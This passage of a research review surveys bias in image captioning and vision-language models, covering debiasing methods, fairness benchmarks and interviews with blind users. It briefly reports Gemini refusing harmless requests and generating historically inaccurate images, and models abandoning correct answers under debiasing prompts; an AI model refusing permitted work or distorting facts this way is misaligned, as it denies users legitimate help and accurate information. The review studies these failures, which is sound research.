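Asking one model to play many describers is unlikely to reproduce the variation in how people describe things. *VEGAS* (2026) compares captions of video clips by Google's Gemini with captions of the same clips by several people. Gemini's captions were close to the human average but covered only a small part of the human variation. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026) had models describe street scenes in the roles of many different people, with about 1,200 responses per image. The roles changed how the models justified their judgements more than they changed the captions,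 which stayed very similar.

### Captions from several cultures

Van Miltenburg's idea of training on multicultural data could only reduce habits of description that differ between cultures. Suppose American writers call a woman "Asian" in 60% of captions and Chinese writers do so in 10%, while writers in both countries call a woman with a baby a mother in 70%. Mixing the captions equally lowers "Asian" to 35% but leaves "mother" at 70%.

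Captions of the same images differ across languages. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) found in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* that a set of captions in three languages mentioned on average 46% more objects than a set in one language. *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026) also reports systematic differences between Hindi and English speakers' captions.

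Ye and colleagues also translated captions from seven languages into English, then trained a captioning model on each language's captions and another on a mixture of all seven. In a test with captions from a Google service, each single-language model did best on captions from its own language. The mixed model never came first but did fairly well on all of them. With human captions, it came second only to the language's own model in five of the seven languages. This is roughly what van Miltenburg hoped for, a model less tied to one country's habits. But Ye and colleagues counted objects and their attributes and did not test for stereotypes.

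Kamath and colleagues got less encouraging results for information that everyone leaves out of captions. Adding translated captions to CLIP's training data made the model worse at judging position, number and time. Its score on negation rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit these kinds of information. That may be true, and it could explain a lack of improvement, but it doesn't explain as well why counting scores fell from 43% to 23%, so something else probably went wrong too.

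Learning one culture's habits of describing images does not help much with another's. Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, had a language model rewrite English captions to resemble Japanese ones, using a Japanese speaker's caption of a similar photograph as a guide. They then translated the results into Japanese and trained a model to match pictures with captions. Its average success rate was 38.5% when trained on plain translations, 41.2% on the guided rewrites and 44.7% on captions that Japanese speakers had written. When they tested on Chinese and Czech captions, rewrites made without a Japanese guide worked slightly better than guided ones.

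The presence-and-mention model suggests a way to use these differences without averaging them. If *g* stands for a group of writers, then

*h*_g(*y* | *I*) = Σⱼ *r*_g(*y* | *z* = *j*, *I*) · *v*(*z* = *j* | *I*).

All groups would share *v*, because they are looking at the same picture, but each would have its own *r*. Such a model could represent a woman's appearance once and still predict that American writers are more likely than Chinese writers to mention that she is Asian. The studies above supply the parts, but none combines them.

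### BioPro

*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model describes a picture, without changing the captions or the trained model. Its aim comes from work on difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently only where the context calls for it. The caption should say "person" for a skateboarder seen from behind, but "woman" if the picture clearly shows a woman.

The method has four steps:

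1. Take 5,000 computer-generated pictures of men and 5,000 of women, in pairs that differ as little as possible except in gender. For each pair, subtract the model's internal numbers for one picture from those for the other.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to find the few directions along which these differences are largest. The main experiment used two.
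3. Measure how far a new photograph's numbers extend along the strongest gender direction. A small value suggests that the person's gender is unclear.
4. If the value is below a threshold, remove the gender directions before the model writes its caption. Otherwise, change nothing.

If *x* is the model's list of numbers for a picture and the columns of *U* are the gender directions, the removal step is

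*x*′ = *x* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*x*).

BioPro's formula for a single direction is the one Bolukbasi's group used on word embeddings. But BioPro applies it only to some pictures, which partly answers the complaint that removing bias also removes information.

To set the threshold δ, Lin and colleagues used COCO photographs that already had gender labels. They chose the value that maximizes

(share of ambiguous pictures below δ) + λ × (share of clear pictures above δ).

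A larger λ protects more of the clear pictures. In the main experiment, it was 3.

For the evaluation, they counted how often captions contained a gendered word. Let *B*ₙ be the percentage for ambiguous pictures and *B*ₑ the percentage for clear ones. The combined error is

√(*B*ₙ² + (*B*ₑ − *B*ₑ,base)²),

where *B*ₑ,base is the percentage for clear pictures before any correction. A method does well if it removes gendered words from captions of ambiguous pictures and keeps them for clear ones. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, an openly available vision-language model. LIBRA is an earlier method that corrects captions after the model has written them, and METEOR scores captions against human ones.

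| Method | Gendered words, ambiguous pictures | Gendered words, clear pictures | Combined error | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.2% | 80.3% | 36.2 | 0.317 |
| Instruction in the prompt (better of two) | 21.8% | 61.8% | 28.6 | 0.325 |
| LIBRA | 64.1% | 90.2% | 64.9 | 0.339 |
| BioPro on every picture | 20.3% | 61.9% | 27.4 | 0.312 |
| BioPro on selected pictures | 23.0% | 68.7% | 25.7 | 0.315 |

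BioPro had the lowest combined error, and selecting the pictures helped. On a newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, the error fell much less, from 15.9 to 14.9, although no other method improved on the original model.

The percentages make the method look more selective than it was, because the test set had about 1,700 ambiguous pictures and 5,400 clear ones. On LLaVA-1.5, BioPro removed gendered words from roughly 225 captions of ambiguous pictures, as intended, but also from about 620 captions of clear ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a reader loses when "woman" becomes "person". The measure also counts any gendered word as a success for a clear picture, so a caption that calls a woman a man would pass.

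BioPro would not remove the unsupported claim that the man is the woman's boss. The photograph clearly shows a man and a woman, so the method would probably leave the caption unchanged, including "her boss". A researcher could not easily extend it by making pairs of pictures that differ only in who manages whom, because the two pictures in each pair would look identical. A better test would swap the man and the woman and check whether the caption still calls the man the boss.

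### Scoring each output separately

LIBRA had the highest METEOR score in the table, but it used gendered words in 64% of the captions for people whose gender was unclear. On LLaVA-NeXT, it again scored highest and used gendered words in 69% of these captions. METEOR may favour such guesses because it compares captions with human ones, and people also write "man" or "woman" for indistinct figures. That can't fully explain the scores, because the prompt instruction also raised METEOR on LLaVA-1.5 while reducing gendered words. Still, choosing a system by METEOR would have meant choosing the one that guessed gender most often. LIBRA ranked last on a score that compares captions with the picture instead of with human captions.

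The choice of reference captions can change a model's score considerably. Ye and colleagues' English-trained model scored 0.271 against English captions and 0.219, about a fifth less, against Russian ones, although the model's own captions were the same in both tests. A system that avoids stereotypes can lose points in the same way. For example, the invented caption "A woman is talking to a man" scored below "A worker is talking to her boss".

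Misra and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their outputs against both captions and object labels, but not when they generated captions. They gave the mention probabilities to a caption generator, and its BLEU score rose from 27.7 to 29.2. They did not report a score for captions based on visible presence.

A model with two outputs needs two answer keys for image 8063007. The correct answer about what is visible is that the picture doesn't show who manages whom, and a model that names a boss is wrong however many describers agree with it. The answer key for what people write is a proportion. Three of the five captions give one person authority over another, so the human distribution is 0.6 for stating a rank and 0.4 for not stating one.

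The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized offers a suitable measure for such proportions, the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If 60% of people state a rank, a system that predicts 60% has a distance of 0. A system that predicts 100% has a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and one that predicts 0% has a distance of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The 0% prediction is the cautious answer and is right about the picture, but it is the worst of the three at predicting what people write.

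Five captions are too few to measure accurately how people describe a photograph, though. If 60% of all describers would state a rank, the proportion in a random sample of five has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. With 100 captions, it falls to about 5 points. Researchers who want to test predictions of human descriptions would probably do better to collect many captions for a few hundred photographs than five for each of 30,000.

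## Tests of whether models tell facts about groups from stereotypes

Few finished systems have separate outputs for what is true and what people expect, so researchers must judge from a system's answers whether it uses information about groups appropriately. A system can wrongly apply a stereotype or a statistic to one person, such as by captioning a man in an office as the boss. It can also ignore a relevant difference between groups, as Google's Gemini chatbot did in February 2024.

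### Gemini's pictures of people

Gemini became notorious about three weeks after it gained the ability to generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were outraged by its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by its apparent refusal to draw white people. Google had paused the feature by 23 February.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users worldwide who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

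Google's attempt to avoid one kind of bias therefore produced historically inaccurate images. The case is weaker evidence about removing stereotypes from training data, because Raghavan does not explain how the tuning worked, and Google may not have changed the training data.

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of error in a large set of safety tests and calls it "overkill fairness", meaning a loss of historical or factual accuracy in the pursuit of fairness. It is easy to measure for groups whose members were all of one sex or race. Every pope has been a man, for example, so if 30 of 100 portraits of eighteenth-century popes show women, the generator has an error rate of 30%, even if it shows equal numbers of men and women as nurses.

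Xu and colleagues found severe unfairness, overkill fairness or both in the models they tested, which included DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. They also found a trade-off between the two faults among models that read images and answer in text.

### Fact-or-Fair

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also prompted by the Gemini case, uses questions to test for both faults. Its questions are based on 19 US statistics on matters such as income, crime and life expectancy. The objective ones ask which sex, or which of four racial groups, has the highest or lowest figure.

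Huang and colleagues' subjective questions are about individuals. In one, a supermarket guard has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting. The model gets only each person's name, age, gender and race. The researchers think a fair model should choose at random, because it should not judge an individual by a group's statistics.

They also added three kinds of context, each based on a known error of human judgement:

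- People expect individuals to match their group, so one version first states which groups have the highest and lowest figures.
- People blame one person's behaviour on the character of a whole group, so another version mentions a news story about someone of a particular race and gender.
- People favour their own group, so a third version tells the model to assume a race and gender.

The factuality score is the share of answers that match the statistics. The fairness score has two parts. One is entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that name group *i*, and there are *k* groups, then

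*S*_E = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*.

This is 1 if the model names every group equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. The other part, *S*_KLD, is based on the KL divergence between a model's answers about the highest figure and its answers about the lowest. It is 1 if the two sets of answers are distributed identically, and it approaches 0 as they diverge. The full score is

*S*_fair = *S*_E + *S*_KLD − *S*_E × *S*_KLD.

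A model can get a high score by doing well on only one part. An image generator that drew a man every time would score a perfect 1, because it would treat "highest" and "lowest" alike. Huang and colleagues accept this result because they consider such a model unbiased towards any group, but a user might consider it biased because it never draws a woman.

### What the trade-off proof assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that high factuality limits entropy. Suppose a share *a* of the answers to a question is correct. Entropy is then highest when the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other *k* − 1 options, so it cannot exceed

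[−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

For example, a researcher asks a model 100 times whether men or women in the US have the higher average weekly income. The correct answer is men.

| Times the model answers "men" | Factuality | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that both scores come from the same answers, so it does not apply when the scores come from different questions. A model could always answer that men earn more on average, yet choose at random when asked whether a particular man or a particular woman earns more. It would get full marks for factuality on the objective question and for entropy on the subjective one. The proof therefore doesn't show that a developer has to give up factuality to get fairness. It also covers only entropy,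 not the full fairness score.

The table gives the 2025 results as percentages. Guessing would give a factuality score of 50% for gender and 25% for race.

| Model | Factuality, gender | Factuality, race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 44.4 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 96.7 | 47.2 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
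| WizardLM-2 | 96.7 | 44.4 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| Midjourney (images) | 48.9 | 25.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| DALL-E 3 (images) | 58.4 | 30.3 | 96.4 | 84.9 |
| SDXL-Turbo (images) | 52.0 | 22.5 | 98.6 | 74.4 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro (images) | 49.1 | 23.5 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

The paper gives Flux a fairness score of 30.4 for race and comments on how low it is. But Flux's two component scores, 0.574 and 0.303, give 0.703 by the paper's formula, so 30.4 is probably a copying error.

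The language models did roughly what van Miltenburg hoped for, at least for gender. They got most of the facts right and seldom based answers about individuals on them. They were much less accurate on facts about race.

The models were more likely to apply group statistics to individuals when the prompt stated those statistics. They then picked the person of the race with the highest figure 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A news story about one other person raised the rate to between 35% and 44%, although it gave no information about the people in the question. A developer who supplies a system with base rates, so that it doesn't have to learn them from biased text, would therefore have to check that the system doesn't apply them to individuals.

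The image generators' factuality scores mean less, partly because no portrait can be a correct answer to prompts such as "a portrait of a person representing" the highest crime rate. Huang and colleagues also used software to identify the race of the people in the pictures, and it was wrong about 20% of the time in a check of 100 images. Midjourney's gender score shows the weakness in the fairness formula. Its pictures were less varied than DALL-E 3's (entropy of 0.74 against 0.87), but it got the higher fairness score because it drew a similar mix of men and women for "highest" and "lowest" prompts.

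The facts depend on the choice of measure, country and year. The crime figure, for example, counts recorded offenders, so it reflects who the police catch as well as who commits crimes. All 19 statistics are American, and their sources date from different years between 2019 and 2024.

### When a difference should count

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each to test difference awareness. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. BioPro later tried to build difference awareness into captioning.

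Four sets are descriptive, with answers that come from facts about religion, occupations, US law and asylum. One question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians. The other four are normative, meaning their answers depend on values. They cover harmful assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

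Wang and colleagues left out a third common type of test, in which a model completes sentences such as "The woman worked as". These tests don't specify whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues put CrowS-Pairs, one of the tests in the Fraunhofer experiment, in this category.

The tests use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers among the 1,000 questions where groups differ. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly favours a group in the other 1,000 questions. If a model gets 600 of the first thousand right and wrongly favours a group in 200 of the second, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing gives a third on both.

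In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added common debiasing instructions, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." These lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Some models abandoned correct answers. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Given a similar instruction in an informal test in January 2025, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

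Instructions to pay attention to group differences raised difference awareness but generally lowered contextual awareness, because the models also began to favour groups where they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can teach a model when differences matter.

### Results from October 2026

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the normative tests with newer models in October 2026. The table shows each model's difference awareness, as a percentage, in its first answer and in its answer after a follow-up. The second figure is an average over three follow-ups, two that asked the model to avoid bias and one that only repeated the question.

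| Questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 → 0.8 | 42.2 → 20.6 | 38.2 → 41.3 |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1 → 12.0 | 49.7 → 32.6 | 13.1 → 49.5 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 → 24.8 | 29.2 → 27.4 | 11.8 → 7.2 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 → 11.6 | 62.7 → 36.5 | 55.8 → 39.1 |

The averages fell for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6 on every set, while the results for GLM-5.1 were mixed. The paper's tables seem to label the three follow-ups inconsistently, so it is hard to separate the effect of the debiasing instructions from the effect of repeating the question. But two of the follow-ups cut GPT-5.6 Luna's score on affirmative action from 76.8% to below 7%, and at least one of those two must have been a debiasing instruction.

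Zhang and colleagues argue that the models can recognize relevant differences but default to treating groups equally because it is simpler. They had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering, which raised difference awareness for all three models on all four sets.

However, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the affirmative action questions, when it mattered in only half. Its difference awareness rose to 89.7%, but its accuracy on the full set fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. On offensive phrases, its difference awareness was almost the same whether the researchers gave it the correct decision (43.9%) or the opposite one (42.7%), so the decision seems to have had little effect on its answers.

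These scores may understate what the models can do, because Zhang and colleagues limited each answer to a single token, which kept the models from reasoning in writing first.

The normative scores also depend on which answers are counted as correct. On affirmative action, a model loses marks if it says that no extra effort is needed to recruit an underrepresented group into a well-paid job, though many people would give that answer on principle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets whose values suit their purpose rather than average across all eight.

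### Images that do not show rank or occupation

Testing for guesses like the one in "her boss" requires a different method, which changes only the apparent race or gender of the person in the picture. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) used an image generator to make 50 scenes, each in four nearly identical versions showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. An unbiased model should either decline to guess or give the same answers for all four.

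All four models tested linked typically male jobs with men more than with women. They tended to call a man in scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse. In a restaurant, they tended to call a man the manager and a woman a server, which is close to the guess about the boss.

The researchers also asked directly, "Is this person the boss or the employee?" They compared the answers only between Black and white people, not between men and women, and the differences were small and mixed. Each picture focused on one person, so the test could not show whether a model calls the man the boss when a man and a woman appear together.

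When the models described pictures freely, they often used words such as "African-American" for Black people but did not call white people white. Flickr30K's caption writers had a similar habit.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence about gender and rank from text. It tested ChatGPT and Gemini in Italian with pairs of jobs. When the prompt contained "she", Gemini always chose "assistant" over "manager".

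Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, applied the matched-image method to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They edited only the faces in 48 real photographs of people in six jobs, making ten versions of each photograph. The models saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose which person appeared to earn more. The clothes, pose and background were the same, so there was no good reason to choose either person.

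In these results from January 2026, the models tended to choose men, and they often chose almost every other group over Black women. When asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching, they favoured women. The researchers discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model had explicitly refused to choose. Discarding these refusals makes the models look more willing to guess than they were, and for a captioning system, refusing would have been the best answer.

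### Forced guesses and free descriptions

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji show how much the form of the question matters in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026). They tested four small open models on generated pictures of workers whose faces were hidden or missing. They asked each model to describe what the person was doing and, separately, to guess whether the person was male or female. The table includes only LLaVA's free descriptions, because the other three models almost never mentioned gender in theirs.

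| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | LLaVA's free descriptions that give a gender | Forced guesses of "male", range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 12% | 58–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 8% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 35% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 37% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 27% | 40–73% |

The forced guesses follow neither the base rates nor the usual stereotypes. Every model guessed "female" at least as often for pilots as for hairdressers. When asked to explain its guess about a florist, one model wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women" and then guessed male. The pictures may account for some of these results, since a figure without a face can still have a man's build, and only one person checked the pictures for signs of gender.

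Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal numbers. For each small patch of a picture, they found the 20 closest words in a list of male and female terms and checked which gender was more common. For some occupations, such as babysitter, female terms were more common even though the model answered "male". Averaged across the models, the female signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded before the output. A forced answer therefore doesn't reliably show which associations a model has learned.

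Forced guesses are also a poor guide to the captions a model will write. Three of the four models left gender out of nearly all their descriptions, so a researcher using only forced guesses would greatly overestimate how often these models' captions assign a gender to someone whose gender isn't visible.

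## Interviews with people who use image descriptions and people described in them

Testing a model can show whether its captions include guesses about people's gender or rank, but not whether anyone wants those guesses. Researchers most often justify captioning systems as useful to blind people, some of whom also appear in the photographs. A caption can be typical of how people write and still leave out what a blind reader wanted to know, or describe someone in words that person would reject.

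### Describing oneself and asking about others

For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads aloud what is on a screen. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three belonged to both groups. Nineteen knew that others had misdescribed them, and 13 said this had affected them badly. One Indian participant said that other blind people took her for white because of how she talked.

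Participants wanted describers to use the words they use for themselves. If a describer can't find these out, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details to identity labels: skin tone instead of race, clothes and hair instead of gender, a white cane instead of a disability. Some pointed out that "medium skin tone" means little to a person who has never seen colour, and a few transgender and non-binary participants wanted describers to include their correct gender because it affirmed who they were. Two participants thought that a sighted describer who makes assumptions about identity should share them. This was the closest any participant came to wanting stereotypes left in, and it concerned assumptions about identity, not about relationships such as who is someone's boss.

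Of the 21 participants who regularly posted their own photographs with descriptions, 20 mentioned what they were doing and 17 mentioned things like canes and guide dogs, but only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities, and not in every post. Most said their friends already knew these details. Flickr30K's writers also seldom mentioned that someone was white, but they didn't know who would read their captions.

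The interviewees wanted to know about other people's appearance much more often than they described their own. Nineteen wanted such details when a conversation was about identity, and ten when they were looking for a particular perspective, such as a book by an author from a certain background. Twelve wanted them to judge whom they were talking to and thirteen to learn who appears in the media, though the paper also gives these two figures the other way round. One Black DeafBlind man argued online with an activist without knowing she was a woman, and she told him he was behaving like a typical man towards a woman.

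Several participants justified such requests by saying that blind people should get the same information from an image as sighted people. A caption can match what sighted people write without meeting that standard. Sighted people can see skin colour in Flickr30K's photographs of white babies, but only about one in 500 captions of those photographs mentions it. Adding skin tone to more of them would make them less like what people usually write and closer to what these participants asked for. Some, however, worried that mentioning appearance every time would give it more weight than it has for someone who glances at a picture.

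The interviewees disagreed about whether software should describe race, gender and disability. Six favoured releasing such features, nine wanted to wait until developers had dealt with the risks, and ten doubted that the technology was suitable at all. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on photographs of themselves. The app sometimes described them as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

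### The same photograph in different places

In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and had them visit websites they might use. The title comes from a participant's complaint about a Facebook description that listed only a person, shoes and trees. Participants wanted different descriptions depending on where a picture appeared.

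| Setting | Details that participants wanted |
|---|---|
| News | Why the picture is there, what is happening, and sometimes people's race, to check whom the outlet shows |
| Social media | Who is in the picture, their expressions and what they are doing |
| Shopping | Colour, cut and fit of clothes, the model's build, scratches or dents on used goods |
| Employers' websites | Whether staff look happy, how they dress, whether the board is all white men |
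| Dating | Hair, build, race or skin tone, tattoos |

The answers about dating sites are hypothetical, since none of the 28 participants had ever visited one. Microsoft's summary of the study lists attractiveness among the details people might want on a dating site, but one participant said he didn't want a third party telling him someone was handsome. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) went on to study how the reader's goal and the setting together change what a description should contain.

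These answers count against any single rule for editing captions. Deleting every mention of race would frustrate a reader who is checking a newspaper's choice of pictures, and adding it everywhere would not help someone buying a jacket. Leaving the captions unedited doesn't meet these different needs either, because their writers did not know where the pictures would appear.

Interviews like these are good for finding out what views exist. If 10% of blind readers held some view, interviews with 28 of them chosen at random would miss it about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). They would miss a view held by 2% more than half the time. One blind reader who wants to know the race of board members is enough to refute the claim that blind readers have no use for such information.

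Small samples are much worse at measuring how common a view is. Six of Bennett and colleagues' 25 participants favoured releasing software that describes identity, and even with a random sample the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 45%. Twenty-four of the 25 preferred visible details, which is stronger evidence because the same calculation puts the share at about 80% or more. But Bennett and colleagues recruited through leaders of activist groups, and acknowledge that their participants were unusually comfortable talking about identity. Stangl and colleagues recruited 25 of their 28 participants around one American city, and deliberately reported the range of answers instead of counting them.

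### Equal access without labelling strangers

Telling blind readers what sighted people see in an image can mean labelling strangers by their looks. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares how Facebook and two museums handled this conflict. It relies on public statements and does not test how the policies worked in practice.

Facebook introduced automatic image descriptions in 2016. Thirty people picked out the prominent things in a sample of its photographs, and the company took the 200 most common. It then removed 103, including words for gender and vague adjectives such as "young", but kept "beard" and "jewelry". The software used a term only when its confidence was at least about 80%, or up to 98% for a few sensitive terms.

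| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt museum, New York | Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Only at very high confidence | Skin tone if clearly visible; ethnicity if known and verified | Skin tone if clearly visible; race if obvious and known |
| Gender | Never | If "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | If clearly evident and verifiable |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | From "baby" to "older person" | From "baby" to "older person" |

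Other companies made different choices. In 2020 Google's image-labelling service replaced "man" and "woman" with "person", while Amazon's still sorted faces into male and female in April 2021. Facebook and the museums differed partly for practical reasons. The Chicago museum had about 2,500 works to describe, while people uploaded 350 million images to Facebook every day.

Facebook had, in effect, found out what people mention and then removed half of it. The resulting descriptions were sparse. The software described a photograph of President Kennedy's car moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car". The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". The descriptions were sparse partly because of the removal and partly because Facebook thought the technology of the time was too unreliable to write full sentences.

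A model can assign high confidence to an inappropriate label. Hanley and colleagues point out that software might recognize a wheelchair almost perfectly, but that mentioning it could still draw needless attention to someone's disability. Other labels, such as those for gender, may describe something a photograph can't show. The same is true of "boss", even if a model trained on workers' guesses assigns it high confidence.

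Describing only visible details, as Bennett's participants preferred, lets blind readers draw their own conclusions, but the choice of details still influences those conclusions. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a description that mentions only a person and red nail polish, which suggests the person is a woman. Similarly, "a man with his arms crossed looks at a woman" doesn't mention rank, but a reader may well picture the man as a boss.

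A system could instead report its level of certainty. Facebook tried this for each item, but users found it "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so the company began every description with "Image may contain". This suggests that users might also struggle with captions that report how many describers took the man for the boss.

### Harms to the people in the picture

*It's Complicated* is partly about how it feels to be misdescribed. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, sorts the harms to people in photographs into five types. A caption can deny people the chance to identify themselves, as Seeing AI did when it called a non-binary person a woman. It can reify a social group by treating a link between looks and identity as natural when history and culture produced it. It can also repeat a stereotype, erase a group by failing to recognize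 its members or things associated with them, or demean people.

Captions can show signs of stereotyping even when every word is true, if they mention some things more often for one group than another. The researchers tested VinVL, then a leading captioning system, on COCO photographs. After they accounted for the size and position of objects, VinVL was less likely to mention a visible tie if the person looked female, and less likely to mention a visible dress if the person looked male. It also failed to mention darker-skinned people about 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

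Models can also add labels that people didn't use. Zhao and colleagues found racial or cultural words in 14 captions from one of the newer systems they tested. For 10 of the captioned images, the human captions had no such words.

The researchers searched the captions for four known insults, such as calling Black men "boys" or women "girls", and found 178 cases in the human captions and 27 in VinVL's. But each photograph had five human captions and only one from VinVL, which could account for most of the gap.

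"Girl" was the most common of the four. It also appears in the only caption of image 8063007 that van Miltenburg did not flag, which pairs "a blond girl" with "a bald man". Deleting the four captions flagged for unwarranted inferences would therefore leave a description that is probably demeaning by this study's standards.

### Guidelines that start from the reader

In 2020, van Miltenburg gave other reasons besides speculation for not judging software by crowdsourced captions. The descriptions vary so much that it is unclear what a good one looks like. He blamed this partly on workers not knowing what the captions were for. A colleague had told him that workers writing German captions for one dataset discussed its purpose on online forums. People also write negations such as "not wearing a shirt", which he thought the systems of the time could not produce.

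He complained that researchers who interview blind users don't look at how human descriptions vary, and that those who build captioning systems ignore existing guidelines. He proposed combining two kinds of evidence. Stangl's interviews show which features of people readers want to hear about, and his own list of labels from Flickr30K shows which features describers mention. Using both should make the guidelines less likely to miss something.

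This is compatible with his 2016 worry that removing stereotypes makes captions less representative. He still valued the captions as a "unique opportunity" to study how people talk about images, and for that purpose they should stay as they are. But he no longer accepted that a system should be judged by how closely its output resembles them. A caption written for a blind reader should follow the guidelines even if few people would write it that way. This is consistent with his earlier view that systems might suppress biases when they write and use them to interpret what others write.

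The interviews suggest that such guidelines would have to change with the setting. That makes his proposed automatic checks harder to build, because a program would need information about why someone is reading as well as which words to flag.

### Blind users of current models

Much of the newer research is about apps that answer questions as well as describe pictures. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One enjoyed learning from a description that her friend was East Asian, but she objected when the app called a cat peaceful and happy, and said maybe she wanted "only" the facts. Another participant wanted "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman", much as Bennett's participants had preferred visible details. But she liked the app's guesses about her dogs' moods, as long as she could change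 them.

Cautious wording can also disappoint readers. One participant mentioned as a shortcoming that the app described a woman with short hair as "a person". Methods such as BioPro are designed to produce that description when gender is unclear, so a description that passes a fairness test may still seem to a reader to be missing information.

Bias concerns users as well as researchers. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) asked survey participants to rate the seriousness of bias and other problems, such as misinformation and delay, from a list that visually impaired people had helped to shape. In an example from *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model interpreted a flight attendant's stiff posture as a way of coping with "a possible vision impairment", although nothing in the image indicated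 one. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the audit compares responses to different prompts.

Interviews depend on what people remember and notice, and a blind user may not notice a wrong description. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, therefore collected users' photographs and their conversations with an app that ran on GPT-4o. Twenty experienced users produced 551 diary entries over two weeks. The app's descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2% of users' questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some errors were hard to detect and potentially dangerous, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Users still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

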